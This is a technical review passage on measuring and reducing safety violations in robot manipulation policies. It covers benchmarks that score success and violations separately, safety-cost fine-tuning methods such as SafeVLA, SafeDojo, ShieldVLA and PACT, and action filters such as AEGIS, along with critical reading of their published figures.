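Even a filter that works perfectly can allow harms that its safe set was not defined to exclude. Keeping a gripper away from a laptop does not stop it from tipping a full cup over the keyboard, and a limit on the hand's speed does not limit how hard it squeezes an egg. A KL bound is still useful because it limits the rate even of accidents that nobody listed. To calculate that limit, the developer has to measure the base policy's accident rate with the filter running. Passing both policies' actions through the same filter cannot increase the divergence between them in any state, by the data-processing inequality. But the divergence between a filtered policy and an unfiltered one can be infinite. For example, a filter that caps speed can give the exact value of the cap a positive probability, while a Gaussian base policy gives any single value a probability of zero.

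## Benchmarks that count success and safety violations separately

A KL ceiling on accidents and a safety budget both depend on counting violations, but most robot benchmarks count only successes. Several benchmarks from 2026 check each attempt for both task success and safety. Their results show that task success does not measure safety. Nearly all of the policies they tested learned by supervised imitation, so the results do not show that reinforcement learning or a KL bound causes violations.

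### Turning safety into a count

A simulator keeps track of every object's position and contacts, so software can check simple statements at each step, such as "the jar is on the table". Temporal logic combines these statements into rules about their order. One set of tasks in *MANIGUARD* asks the robot to close a jar and then carry it. Part of the safety rule is

$$\text{on table}\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{closed},$$

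where $\mathbf{W}$ means "weak until". The jar must stay on the table unless and until it is closed. Software turns the rule into a small state machine, which enters a permanent violation state if the jar leaves the table while open. A robot that never touches the jar obeys the rule. An ordinary "until" would also require the jar to be closed eventually, so it would count an idle robot as unsafe and mix up safety with success.

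*SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) resets the state machine after the robot recovers, so it can count several violations in a single attempt. It also counts triggering events, the moments when a rule starts to apply. For example, picking up a cup triggers the rule that the grasp must stay stable until release, and letting go triggers the rule that the cup must come to rest within five seconds.

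Each benchmark's designers decide what counts as a violation. Huang and colleagues count any unintended contact that lasts more than a second, regardless of its force. The rules in *MANIGUARD* cover dropping, tipping, spilling, touching food and doing things in the wrong order, but not force. Neither benchmark could distinguish a light touch on the table from the 8,452.5-newton push described earlier.

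*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures force. Its limits include 200 newtons for contact, 5 millimetres of movement for objects that are not part of the task, and 15 degrees of tilt for an object the robot is carrying. A limit does not apply when the task requires breaking it, so the tilt limit is off when the robot has to slide a bottle into a wine rack. In the paper's tests, forces above 200 newtons typically lasted between 50 and 200 milliseconds, so a rule that requires a violation to last a full second can miss them.

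They also score how far the robot exceeds each limit. For a contact force $F$ above 200 newtons, the score is

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{F-200}{200}\right),$$

which is 0.005 at 201 newtons, 0.5 at 300 and 1 at 400 or more. Each attempt receives the score of its worst violation. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) instead adds up a safety cost over the attempt, as does the SafeVLA training method, so a long, mild violation can outweigh a short, severe one.

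The results depend heavily on the limits. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, Fan and colleagues found that 78% of attempts were safe on average with the 200-newton limit. For the same attempts, the figure was 61% with a 100-newton limit and 87% with a 500-newton limit. The ranking of the policies changed less, so these benchmarks are more useful for comparing policies than for estimating an absolute accident rate.

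### Choosing a denominator

Suppose three robots each attempt a task 100 times. The first never moves, the second often hesitates without touching anything, and the third nearly always starts the task. No attempt contains more than one violation.

| | Idle robot | Hesitant robot | Active robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts in which it touches a task object | 0 | 40 | 90 |
| Triggering events | 0 | 100 | 540 |
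| Violations | 0 | 20 | 27 |
| Violations per attempt | 0% | 20% | 27% |
| Violations per attempt with contact | Undefined | 50% | 30% |
| Violations per triggering event | Undefined | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Measured per attempt, the active robot has the highest violation rate and the idle robot has a rate of zero. But when only attempts in which the robot touches something are counted, the hesitant robot breaks a rule half the time, four times as often as the active robot.

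The right denominator for the violation rate depends on the question. Someone who shares a kitchen with the robot is exposed to every violation, so they care most about the rate per attempt or per hour. An engineer checking whether training made the robot more careful needs one of the other rates. The KL ceiling applies to the rate per attempt, and it remains valid even if the base policy is safe only because it does little, since becoming more active also requires diverging from the base policy.

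*MANIGUARD* calls an attempt "engaged" once any part of the arm touches an object involved in the task. The violation rate per attempt is the share of engaged attempts multiplied by the violation rate among them. Measuring violations only among engaged attempts removes the credit for doing nothing, but a robot that brushes against a cup and stops still counts the same as one that completes a long task. Counting the events that trigger a safety rule accounts for that difference. Huang and colleagues also measure coverage, the share of the rules triggered in human demonstrations that the policy triggers too. A policy with low coverage may look safe because it barely started the task.

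### Fine-tuning that makes a robot more active

*MANIGUARD* used 200 household tasks for a simulated Franka arm, with 40 demonstrations of each. Every demonstration completed the task without breaking a safety rule. *MANIGUARD* fine-tuned π0, π0.5, GR00T N1.6 and the smaller SmolVLA by imitation, and ran each policy three times on every task. It could compare the results with the original version for three of the four models.

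| Policy | Engaged attempts | Violations among engaged attempts | Violations among all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 41.3% → 83.7% | 54.0% → 20.9% | 22.3% → 17.5% |
| π0 | 56.3% → 95.8% | 29.6% → 24.8% | 16.7% → 23.8% |
| SmolVLA | 33.0% → 88.7% | 51.2% → 42.1% | 16.8% → 37.3% |

Fine-tuning made all three policies safer in the attempts where they engaged with the task, but they also engaged far more often. For π0 and SmolVLA, the increase in engagement outweighed the safety gain, so their overall violation rates rose even though every demonstration was safe. The original policies had looked safe in 78% to 83% of attempts while completing less than 2% of them. In half to four-fifths of those safe attempts, the robot never touched a task object.

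A policy's overall violation rate among engaged attempts can also fall without the policy becoming safer at every task. One group of tasks involves wiping a dirty container and pouring food into it without touching or dropping the food. In these tasks, π0 broke the rule in 12 of 44 engaged attempts (27%) before fine-tuning and in 28 of 69 (41%) afterwards, although these numbers are small.

The range given earlier for successes that included a violation, 6% to 21%, makes the fine-tuned policies look safer than they were on the harder tasks. Most of their successes came from one group of tasks, picking an object out of clutter, in which no policy broke a rule. Without that group, the published counts give 12 unsafe successes out of 59 for π0.5, 30 out of 58 for π0, 25 out of 33 for GR00T N1.6 and 12 out of 13 for SmolVLA. Three of the four policies therefore broke a rule in more than half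 of their successes on the harder tasks.

In the same data, fine-tuning raised π0's success rate from 0.7% to 32%, which requires a trajectory KL divergence of at least 0.98 nats. The rise in its violation rate from 16.7% to 23.8% requires only 0.016 nats. Any KL budget large enough for the improvement in success would therefore also have allowed the extra violations. On its own, a budget of 0.98 nats would have allowed a violation rate of up to about 80%. The bound is hypothetical, since the researchers fine-tuned π0 without one.

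The researchers also compared simulation with a physical Franka arm, using three of the policies in 12 matched settings with 30 attempts each. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for success rates but only 0.09 for violation rates. Part of this mismatch may be because the physical scenes were approximate copies and a human operator, rather than software, judged safety in them. Still, the simulated violation rates are a poor guide to violation rates on a real arm.

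### More success at the same violation rate

Huang and colleagues compared three ways of training NVIDIA's robot model GR00T N1.5. The first version learned from a large collection of human and synthetic demonstrations, the second only from demonstrations of the 50 target tasks, and the third from the large collection and then the target-task demonstrations. All three attempted the target tasks 50 times each, in simulated kitchens with unfamiliar objects.

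Success ranged from 17.8% for the first version to 54.7% for the third. Violations per triggering event stayed between 0.049 and 0.055, and the differences were within statistical uncertainty. The third version still broke at least one rule in 35.5% of its attempts.

The average violation rate stayed steady, but the kinds of violation changed. Between the least and most successful versions, the rate of unstable grasps fell from 0.044 to 0.025 per event, while the rate of containment violations, such as spilling or missing the bowl, rose from 0.038 to 0.082. Violations of the rules for reaching into drawers and cabinets appeared only in the versions trained on the target tasks. These changes barely affected the average because 88% of the events concerned either unintended contact or the conditions for starting an action, and the rates for both stayed about the same. Some of the other categories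 had few events, so their rates are less certain.

The flat rate also understates one improvement. Training on the target tasks roughly halved the number of triggering events in the collision category, where each one is an unintended contact. Fewer unintended contacts make the robot safer, but the rate doesn't reflect this because its denominator falls along with the violations. Across all categories, violations and triggering events both fell by 26%, so the most successful version caused fewer violations in total.

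A human reviewer confirmed all 81 violations that the software found in two sets of human demonstrations. The reviewer checked only 19 cases that the software had marked as safe, so the audit provides much less evidence about violations the software may have missed.

Other comparisons also show no consistent link between success and safety. Among the policies that Huang and colleagues tested on LIBERO, the more successful ones had fewer violations per event. Among five policies on RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, the trend was the opposite but not statistically significant. Fan and colleagues found that 15 policies with success rates above 90% on LIBERO still broke a rule in 18% to 28% of attempts. On RoboCasa365, between 38% and 56% of each policy's successes were unsafe. In one task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every success by every policy included a violation.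 The task may be hard to do within the limits, or the limits may be too strict for it.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

None of these three benchmarks tests the same policy before and after reinforcement learning, so none measures whether that training changes the violation rate. Fan and colleagues come closest. They tested 18 policies on LIBERO, including two trained by reinforcement learning. Those two were safe in 76.4% and 78.2% of attempts, while the policies trained by imitation ranged from 71.8% to 82.0%. But the benchmark didn't compare either policy with the version from which its reinforcement learning started, so any difference from the imitation-trained policies could come from the model or its earlier training.

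*Qwen-VLA* (2026) compares a VLA before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only success. The success rate rose from 70.8% to 73.7% on the benchmark used for training and by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points on four others. The comparison covers only success rates, so the number of safety violations could have risen or fallen.

In a smaller experiment, Fan and colleagues tested a single policy, π0.5, before and after a related kind of training. From 1,600 runs on one group of LIBERO tasks, they assembled 607 pairs of successful attempts. Both attempts in a pair began from the same state, but only one was safe. A reward for success alone could not have taught the policy to prefer the safe one, so they used direct preference optimisation. This method trains on recorded comparisons instead of new trial and error, but its objective is derived from maximising a reward with a KL penalty.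 The share of safe attempts rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8% over three training runs, while success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

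## Simulation experiments with safety costs in the training objective

The benchmarks of imitation-trained robots do not show whether reinforcement learning makes a policy more or less dangerous. Several simulation experiments compare policies before and after fine-tuning, with and without a safety cost in the training objective. Fine-tuning on task reward alone had no consistent effect on violations, and on one task it tripled the safety cost. Adding a safety cost usually reduced violations but never eliminated them. Most of these experiments limited each update with clipping or a penalty instead of a KL bound, so they provide more evidence about safety costs than about KL bounds.

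### A force penalty with two anchors

Pang and colleagues trained their ring-tracing policy with both limits on policy change and a penalty on contact force. In PAC-ACT, the KL penalty on each update has a weight of 3.0, and the squared-distance penalty that keeps the policy close to the base policy has a weight of 2.0. The reward also penalises contact forces above 60 newtons. Besides the improvements in success and peak force described earlier, the share of force readings above 60 newtons fell from 4.6% to 0.1%, and the average force fell from 38.7 to 3.9 newtons.

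Three of the 50 attempts in the force test (6%) still exceeded the limit. With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. The test also stopped each attempt after 300 steps, whereas the base policy had needed 485 steps on average in the success test, so it may have missed some of the base policy's excessive forces.

Some of the published force figures contradict each other. The base policy's median peak force is 105.4 newtons, which would mean that at least half of its attempts exceeded 60 newtons, but the reported share is 20%. Two other imitation-trained policies, Diffusion Policy and π0.5, have median peaks of only 6.76 and 8.35 newtons, yet 56% and 88% of their attempts reportedly exceeded 60 newtons. Reassigning the percentages among the four policies would not fix this, because three of the medians are below 60 newtons and only two of the percentages are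 below 50%. The fine-tuned policy's figures, a median of 20.74 newtons and 6% of attempts above 60 newtons, are consistent with each other. Because the base policy's figures are inconsistent, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The anchor to the base policy was also weak when measured by KL divergence. The policy's standard deviation starts at about 0.004, so shifting the mean action by 0.01 produces a divergence of about 3 nats from a base policy with the same noise. The anchor subtracts only $2 \times 0.01^2 = 0.0002$ from the reward for that shift.

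Determining whether the force penalty or the anchors made the policy gentler would require removing them separately and measuring the force each time. Pang and colleagues trained one version that kept both anchors but dropped the force penalty, rewarding only success with a bonus of 12. It still reached 100% success. When they also set the weight of the KL penalty to zero, the probe abandoned the demonstrated path and took a shortcut that touched several target regions directly. Success peaked at 88.5% but was only 22.0% over the whole training run. The KL penalty therefore helped preserve the demonstrated movement. But Pang and colleagues reported no forces for either run, so the experiment does not show whether the KL penalty also kept the probe from pressing too hard.

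### Fine-tuning with a budget for safety costs

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the comparison that the benchmarks lacked. Its base policy is SPOC, a VLA trained by imitation to control a wheeled robot with an arm in simulated homes. In the navigation task, the robot searches several rooms for an object. In the pick-up task, it starts in front of a surface and picks up an object. The fetch task combines the two.

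The safety cost covers five hazards:

- getting stuck or colliding in a tight corner
- hitting an obstacle that the robot saw earlier but can no longer see
- disturbing fragile objects near the target
- knocking down something that was precariously placed
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a hot stove

Each violation adds 1 to the safety cost, and an adaptive multiplier keeps the average total within a limit. Zhang and colleagues set this limit at 20% of the cost reached by FLaRe, an earlier fine-tuning method that rewards only task performance. They also tested a version of FLaRe that subtracts a fixed multiple of the safety cost from the reward. The table shows the success rate and the average safety cost per attempt.

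| Policy | Navigation | Pick-up | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 43.0%, cost 13.5 | 86.0%, cost 10.3 | 14.0%, cost 14.0 |
| Task reward only (FLaRe) | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 60.5%, cost 43.4 |
| Fixed penalty | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 |
| Adaptive multiplier (SafeVLA) | 86.5%, cost 1.9 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

With task reward alone, the safety cost fell slightly in navigation and by about a third in the pick-up task, but it tripled in the fetch task. That increase may be partly because the robot was more active, since the base policy rarely completed a fetch. However, the high cost was not necessary for success, because with the adaptive multiplier the robot succeeded slightly more often than with task reward alone, at less than a fifth of the cost.

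The paper's headline figure is an 83.58% reduction in safety cost relative to FLaRe. Summed over the three tasks, the cost is 62.8 for FLaRe and 10.3 for SafeVLA. The reduction relative to the base policy is 73%. The paper lists SafeVLA's fetch cost as 8.084 in one table and 8.984 in another. The higher value would lower the headline figure to 82% and put the policy slightly over its budget. Tayal and Nambi, who reused the training recipe, list that budget as 8.67.

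The clipping range was the same for the fixed penalty and the adaptive multiplier, and SafeVLA's training loss has no KL term. The large difference in safety cost between the two therefore did not come from a tighter limit on each update. Zhang and colleagues did not report how far either final policy was from the base policy.

The policies differed even more when Zhang and colleagues gave the robots unfamiliar instructions and goals that they almost never achieved. The base policy had an average cost of 14.6, the policy trained on task reward alone 71.7, and SafeVLA 2.2. SafeVLA tended to explore for a while and then stop, which didn't complete the task but was far safer than the other policies' repeated collisions.

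When all five hazards share one budget, training can meet it even if the cost from one hazard rises. In a breakdown by hazard, corners and blind spots made up 94% of the base policy's cost, so training could meet the budget mainly by reducing those two. SafeVLA's cost for touching dangerous equipment was 0.065 per attempt, lower than the base policy's 0.218 but higher than FLaRe's 0.020. Such small numbers could differ by chance. Still, if touching a hot stove is worse than bumping into a corner, it needs a higher cost or its own budget.

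How well the constraint worked also depended on what the robot encountered in training. When Zhang and colleagues trained a navigation policy in one-room scenes without the designed hazards, its safety cost in the full test was 5.0 instead of 1.9, and its success rate was 64.5% instead of 86.5%. Changing the colours in the fetch test raised SafeVLA's cost from 9.0 to 15.3, well above the budget. Replacing words in the navigation instructions with synonyms had less effect on SafeVLA, raising its cost from 1.9 to 2.5, but it raised FLaRe's from 12.4 to 41.5.

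### Predicting collisions in a world model

In SafeVLA, the simulator reports each violation after it happens. *SafeDojo* (2026) instead trains a robot arm inside a world model, a network that predicts what the camera would see after a given action. The world model is a general video generator, fine-tuned for each group of tasks on 1,500 simulated attempts, half of which contain a collision.

The policy proposes a chunk of eight actions, and the world model generates the eight images that would follow. A classifier uses these images to estimate how close the task is to completion. A second network, the safety head, uses the proposed actions and the world model's internal representation of the current scene to predict the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step. The process repeats until the imagined attempt ends. Training compares 16 imagined attempts from the same starting point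 and makes the actions in the better ones more probable.

The safety cost of an attempt is the average predicted collision probability over its 16 most dangerous steps. A step with a predicted probability of 1 adds only 1/16 (about 0.06), so the budget of 0.2 allows roughly three such steps. Once an attempt has 16 of them, further contact adds nothing. The objective also has a term for the KL divergence from a reference policy, but its weight was zero in the experiments, which relied on clipping instead.

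*SafeDojo* compares several methods that start from the same imitation-trained checkpoint on SafeLIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks with obstacles. One of them, WMPO, also trains in a world model but has no safety cost. The table shows the published results averaged over 16 tasks. Each policy attempted each task 50 times.

| Policy | Success | Attempts with a collision | Contact steps per attempt | Success without a collision |
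|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 52.1% | 36.1% | 18.2 | 39.0% |
| PPO, task reward only | 54.1% | 38.6% | 19.4 | 39.9% |
| WMPO, task reward only | 60.6% | 35.6% | 15.4 | 44.9% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 28.8% | 16.1 | 45.0% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 27.3% | 10.6 | 53.3% |

PPO with task reward alone raised the collision rate slightly, possibly by chance. SafeVLA and SafeDojo reduced it by about the same amount. SafeDojo's collision-free success rate was 8.25 percentage points higher than SafeVLA's, mostly because it completed more tasks, since about 17% of each policy's successes still included a collision. SafeDojo's collisions were much shorter, however, which is consistent with a cost that increases with the number of contact steps.

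In a second test with obstacles in new positions, the base policy collided in 29.4% of attempts, SafeDojo in 26.3% and SafeVLA in 24.1%. The world model therefore gave no clear advantage in avoiding them. Its main safety benefit is that no robot has to hit anything during this stage of training.

In tests on imagined attempts, the safety head gave a randomly chosen contact step a higher predicted probability of contact than a randomly chosen safe step at least 91% of the time in every group of tasks. But the labels record only whether the arm touched an obstacle, so a light brush counts the same as a hard impact. The final policy had a predicted cost of 0.101, well within the budget of 0.2, but it collided in more than a quarter of attempts in the real simulator. Meeting the budget in the world model is therefore not evidence that collisions are rare.

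### Fixed penalties and adaptive multipliers

*ContactRL* uses the simplest way to add safety to the objective, a fixed penalty, which it applies to contact force. The robot picks a small object from a person's palm, with a force limit of 50 newtons. The policy is trained from scratch, with no base policy or KL anchor, so the experiment tests the effect of a force penalty on reinforcement learning in general, not on fine-tuning.

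Adding only a force term to the reward cut the share of attempts above the limit from 52% to 13% without slowing the robot. The full design, which reached the 0.2% mentioned earlier, added terms for jerkiness and proximity and also doubled the weight of the force term, so either change could explain the further improvement. The paper also describes the final result as one violation in 1,000 attempts, which would be 0.1%.

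The formula helps to explain why the first force term left so many violations. Reaching the object earns 500 points. At a contact force of $F$ newtons, the force term adds

$$w_s\,(50 - F),$$

where $w_s$ is its weight. The paper writes separate formulas for forces below and above the limit, but both simplify to this expression. Nothing special happens at 50 newtons, and going from 49 to 51 costs only 2 points when $w_s = 1$. A contact at 500 newtons still earns a total of 50 points. Doubling the weight lowers the force at which the total reaches zero from 550 to 300 newtons. The policy always earns more for a gentler touch, but the reward does not treat the safety limit as a limit.

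A designer has to find a suitable penalty weight by trial and error. On the fetch task in *SafeVLA*, the fixed penalty reduced the safety cost from 43.4 to 18.2 but also lowered success from 60.5% to 45.0%. On the pick-up task, it did not reduce the cost. Zhang and colleagues tried several other fixed weights, and none that met the cost limit matched the success rate of the adaptive multiplier. But in *ContactRL*, the policy trained with the tuned reward succeeded about 87% of the time, compared with 33% for constrained policy optimisation and 56% for a Lagrangian method. Careful tuning can therefore make a fixed penalty competitive, at least on a single narrow task.

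An adaptive multiplier also needs tuning. *SafeDojo* trains for only 20 to 100 updates, and each update changes the multiplier by 0.05 times the gap between the predicted cost and the budget, so a cost 0.1 below the budget lowers it by only 0.005. On one task, the multiplier's starting value mattered more than its adaptation. Starting at 0.1, 0.2 or 0.6 gave collision-free success rates of 38%, 58% and 26%. With a starting value of 0.3, the rate was 48% when the multiplier adapted and 46% when it stayed fixed, a difference of one attempt in 50.

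### Turning off the reward in unsafe states

With a penalty, a large enough task reward can always outweigh the safety cost. ShieldVLA, Tayal and Nambi's method, avoids this with the switch described earlier, called a feasibility gate. Training uses only the safety cost where the safety critic rates the policy's current action as too dangerous, and only the task reward everywhere else.

In five simulated environments, ShieldVLA's safety cost was a reported 57% lower on average than SafeVLA's. The costs in the paper's main table give a reduction of 55% when added together, or 47% when each environment counts equally. The reduction ranged from 21% for household navigation to 74% for a Franka arm reaching past a cylinder. An attempt counted as successful only if the robot reached its goal without a violation. The average success rate was 37% with SafeVLA and 50% with ShieldVLA.

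Most of the safety improvement probably came from the critic and its training labels, not from the gate. For a wheeled robot, the safety cost was 14.6 with SafeVLA and 6.9 with ShieldVLA. When Tayal and Nambi kept the same critic but replaced the gate with an adaptive penalty, the cost was 7.8, so this version achieved 88% of ShieldVLA's reduction. The gate made a larger difference to safe success, which was 54% with the gate and 33% with the penalty.

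The penalty is described as acting in every state, but its formula is zero wherever the critic's value is positive. The penalty and the gate therefore differ mainly in dangerous states, where the penalty leaves the task reward in place and the gate removes it. For example, suppose an arm is close to a cylinder and the target is just behind the cylinder. With the penalty, the reward still pulls the arm towards the target, while the gate trains it only to move away from danger until the critic's value recovers.

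A higher threshold for the critic's value makes the gate count more states as unsafe. In a simple simulation of a car that always moves forward, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.15 cut the average cost from 4.24 to 0.08, while success only fell from 42% to 41%. But in the main results for the same car, a threshold of 0.2 gave a cost of 1.3 and a success rate of 32%. This does not fit the trend, so the benefit of a stricter threshold is uncertain.

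### Safety scores from a vision-language model

The critic needs a measure of how dangerous each state is, but a camera image does not include the distance to the nearest obstacle. Tayal and Nambi use a general vision-language model to rate each image on several questions, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is heading towards it. Software combines the ratings into one score and converts it into a safety margin, using a label that records only whether anything unsafe happened during the attempt.

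That label is crude because if a robot drives safely for 99 steps and collides on the hundredth, all 100 images count as unsafe when the software sets the scale. The resulting scores are also weak. For a wheeled robot just before contact, the better of two models, with an expanded set of questions, gave the more dangerous image the worse score 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In household navigation the figure was 55%, although the crude labels may make the scores look worse than they are.

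A comparison with a plain collision signal gave mixed results. The table shows the rate of success without a violation and the average safety cost. Both columns use the same critic and gate.

| Environment | Collision signal | Vision-language scores |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 31%, cost 2.8 | 54%, cost 6.9 |
| Household navigation | 65%, cost 1.6 | 68%, cost 1.4 |
| Household fetch | 60%, cost 7.1 | 49%, cost 5.5 |
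| Franka arm | 25%, cost 1.2 | 45%, cost 3.5 |

For the wheeled robot and the Franka arm, the vision-language scores greatly increased safe success but more than doubled the safety cost. A collision signal gives no warning before contact. Tayal and Nambi suggest that it makes the critic flag too many states as unsafe, so the robot completes fewer tasks and has fewer chances to violate safety constraints. In the fetch task, the vision-language scores lowered both the safety cost and the number of successes.

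Better scores also made little difference to the trained policy. Scores from a smaller vision-language model, which often gave an image the same rating on every question, produced a wheeled-robot policy with a cost of 7.6 and a success rate of 56%, compared with 6.9 and 54% for the larger model. Vision-language scores are most useful for hazards that are easy to see but hard to define in code, such as a knife near the edge of a table. They are less suitable for contact force, because a camera image may look almost the same at 20 newtons as at 70.

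### Staying close to the base policy while removing violations

The methods described so far train the policy to maximize a task reward and treat safety as a constraint or a penalty. *PACT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the task reward and looks for the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the base policy among those that meet the safety budgets. The fine-tuned policy comes first in the divergence, the order that gives the stronger protection against new accidents.

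For fixed cost weights $\lambda_k$, the solution is

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)\,\exp\Big(-\sum_k \lambda_k c_k(s,a)\Big),$$

where $c_k$ are the safety costs. The formula reduces the probability of costly actions and otherwise preserves the base policy's relative preferences. Suppose the base policy presses gently or hard with equal probability, and a hard press has a cost of 1. With a weight of 3, the probability of a hard press falls from 50% to 4.7%, and the KL divergence is 0.50 nats. In an earlier example, a critic with swapped values made the robot press hard 95% of the time at the same divergence. A budget of half a nat can therefore pay for removing a danger or for creating one, depending on what else is in the objective.

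Wu and colleagues apply this to diffusion policies, which produce an action by removing noise in steps, much as flow-based policies do. The probability that such a policy assigns to an action is hard to calculate, but the method doesn't need it. The robot runs its current policy in simulation, and the simulator supplies the positions of the objects. The software uses these to calculate how a small change in the action would change the safety cost. It uses the result to correct the noise prediction in the last few steps of generation, and a copy of the network learns to reproduce the corrected prediction. After training, the robot no longer needs the object positions.

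Applying the full correction at once caused the policy to forget its task. PACT therefore raises the cost weights in stages, each starting from the policy of the previous stage. Wu and colleagues prove that the average divergence in a stage is at most the range of the weighted cost times the fraction of the total weight added in that stage. With a range of 3 and ten equal stages, the bound is 0.3 nats per stage. The reference policy moves, as it does in PPO, but the total drift is limited because the final target is still the formula above. The proof assumes that the network reproduces each target exactly.

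The simulation experiments tested PACT with four base policies on seven tasks for two-armed robots. The safety costs cover geometric errors, such as poking an object with the gripper or holding it at the wrong angle. For Diffusion Policy, the share of attempts without a violation rose from 41% to 65%, and the success rate rose from 45% to 73%. For π0.5, the share without a violation rose from 37% to 62%, and the success rate rose from 56% to 81%. Safety improved least for a policy that uses three-dimensional point clouds, where the share without a violation rose from 32% to 41%. Success could improve without a task reward because many violations, such as a misaligned grasp, also make the task fail.

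Wu and colleagues compared PACT with PPO stabilised with KL regularisation on a subset of four tasks. Starting from the same base policy, PPO raised the average share of safe attempts from 36% to 42%, and PACT raised it to 71%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the KL term, because PPO learns from a score for a whole attempt, while PACT receives a correction for each action and privileged information about the objects. In the seven-task test, between 35% and 59% of PACT's attempts still included a violation. The safety costs do not cover contact force, so a well-aligned gripper could still crush the object it holds.

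### Varying the strength of the KL limit

The most direct test of a KL bound would be to fine-tune one base policy on task reward alone under several KL budgets and record the violations at each. Of the experiments in this section, the closest is one in which Wu and colleagues varied the weights of the safety costs and kept the KL weight fixed. In their objective, multiplying the cost weights by ten has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the KL weight by ten.

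With small cost weights, which make the KL term relatively strong, the policy stayed close to its unsafe starting point and improved slowly. With very large weights, it moved so far that it could no longer do its tasks. Intermediate weights gave the best results. These results support the earlier argument that a strong KL limit can preserve the faults of an unsafe base policy. They do not show how a KL limit affects violations when the training objective is task reward, because in these experiments the safety cost pushed the policy away from the base.

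Even without such a test, the success rates give a lower bound on the divergence. If the policies sample their actions, raising success on SafeVLA's fetch task from the base policy's 14.0% to the 60.5% of the policy trained on task reward requires a trajectory divergence of at least 0.58 nats. Reaching the constrained policy's 63.7% requires at least 0.65 nats. A KL budget too small for the task-reward policy's success rate would therefore also rule out the constrained policy's, even though the constrained policy had less than a fifth of the safety cost. Reducing violations also requires divergence. On a water-pouring task, PACT raised the share of safe attempts from 20% to 64%, which requires at least 0.46 nats.

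A proper test would also need many more attempts than most of these experiments used. Suppose a looser KL budget doubled the rate of excessive force from 5% to 10%. Researchers would need about 435 attempts at each budget to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Pang and colleagues used 50 attempts per policy in their force test.

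## Experiments with safety filters on robot actions

Training with a safety cost still left many collisions in simulation. A safety filter checks each action just before the robot executes it and changes any that would break a limit. In several experiments, filters prevented most collisions with everyday objects, and some also raised task success. Vision errors and unprotected sections of the arm caused some of the remaining collisions. Few filters limit how hard a robot presses on an object it is supposed to touch.

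### One action through a filter

AEGIS, the barrier-function filter that Hu and colleagues built for VLAs, first locates an obstacle. A vision-language model takes the instruction and a camera image and identifies the object most likely to be in the way, such as a red milk carton. A detector draws a box around it, and depth measurements from two cameras are used to turn the boxed region into a cloud of points. The software removes stray points and encloses the rest in the smallest ellipsoid that contains them. Another ellipsoid, with half-widths of 6, 12 and 11 centimetres, encloses the robot's hand.

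The policy then proposes a velocity for the hand. The filter places a plane against the hand's ellipsoid and calculates the distance $h$ from that plane to the obstacle. The plane separates the two ellipsoids as long as $h$ is positive. AEGIS enforces the barrier condition

$$\dot{h} \ge -10h,$$

so the hand may close a gap of 5 centimetres at up to 0.5 metres per second, and a gap of 1 centimetre at up to 0.1. If the proposed velocity breaks the condition, a small optimisation replaces it with the nearest permitted one. This step takes about 0.36 milliseconds, less than 2% of the control cycle.

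Like any barrier filter, AEGIS works the same way whatever the policy's KL divergence from the base policy. Cao, Li and You (2026) tested this kind of independence in *PaCo-VLA* with a filter for contact tasks. The filter limits changes in the arm's simulated mass, damping and stiffness so that the changes cannot add energy to the contact. Of 1,000 deliberately bad proposals, none broke this condition after filtering, but 50.5% did without that part of the filter.

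A filter has to check every action in a chunk. In these tests, π0.5 outputs ten actions at a time, or half a second of motion. If AEGIS checked only the first action, the hand could travel five times the remaining gap by keeping the same velocity. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a filter that checks each action against the arm's measured position immediately before execution. The policy still receives no new information until the chunk ends, so its remaining actions do not account for the filter's corrections.

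### AEGIS on obstacle tasks

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, which adds obstacles to 16 simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a cabinet. Each task has two versions, with the obstacle either near the target object or in the arm's path. Each policy attempted each version 50 times, for a total of 1,600 attempts. The base policy was π0.5, which had learned the original tasks by imitation. It controlled only the hand's position in one setting, and both position and orientation in the other.

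| Setting | Policy | Attempts without a collision | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | π0.5 | 18.7% | 50.9% |
| Position only | π0.5 with AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% |
| Position and orientation | π0.5 | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| Position and orientation | π0.5 with AEGIS | 68.9% | 67.5% |

A filter can lower success by taking options away from the policy, but it can also prevent failures caused by collisions, which were common in these cluttered scenes. The unfiltered arm knocked over obstacles, which then hid the target, or it got stuck against them. A collision did not end an attempt, however. With control of orientation, at least 40% of the unfiltered policy's attempts included a collision and still counted as successes.

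In the longest tasks, with control of orientation, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3% with the filter. Hu and colleagues observed that the filter could push the hand into positions that were rare in the training data, such as unusually high ones, where the policy behaved erratically and did not recover.

Agarwal ran the published AEGIS code on the same benchmark, with a different vision-language model to name the obstacles. Collisions fell from 83.4% to 30.8% of attempts, close to the original result. The success rate rose only from 60.0% to 64.9%, about half the original gain. The safety benefit is better established than the improvement in success. The benchmark counts a collision when the obstacle moves by more than a millimetre, so it treats a nudge the same as knocking the obstacle off the table. It would not count a hard push against an object that does not move.

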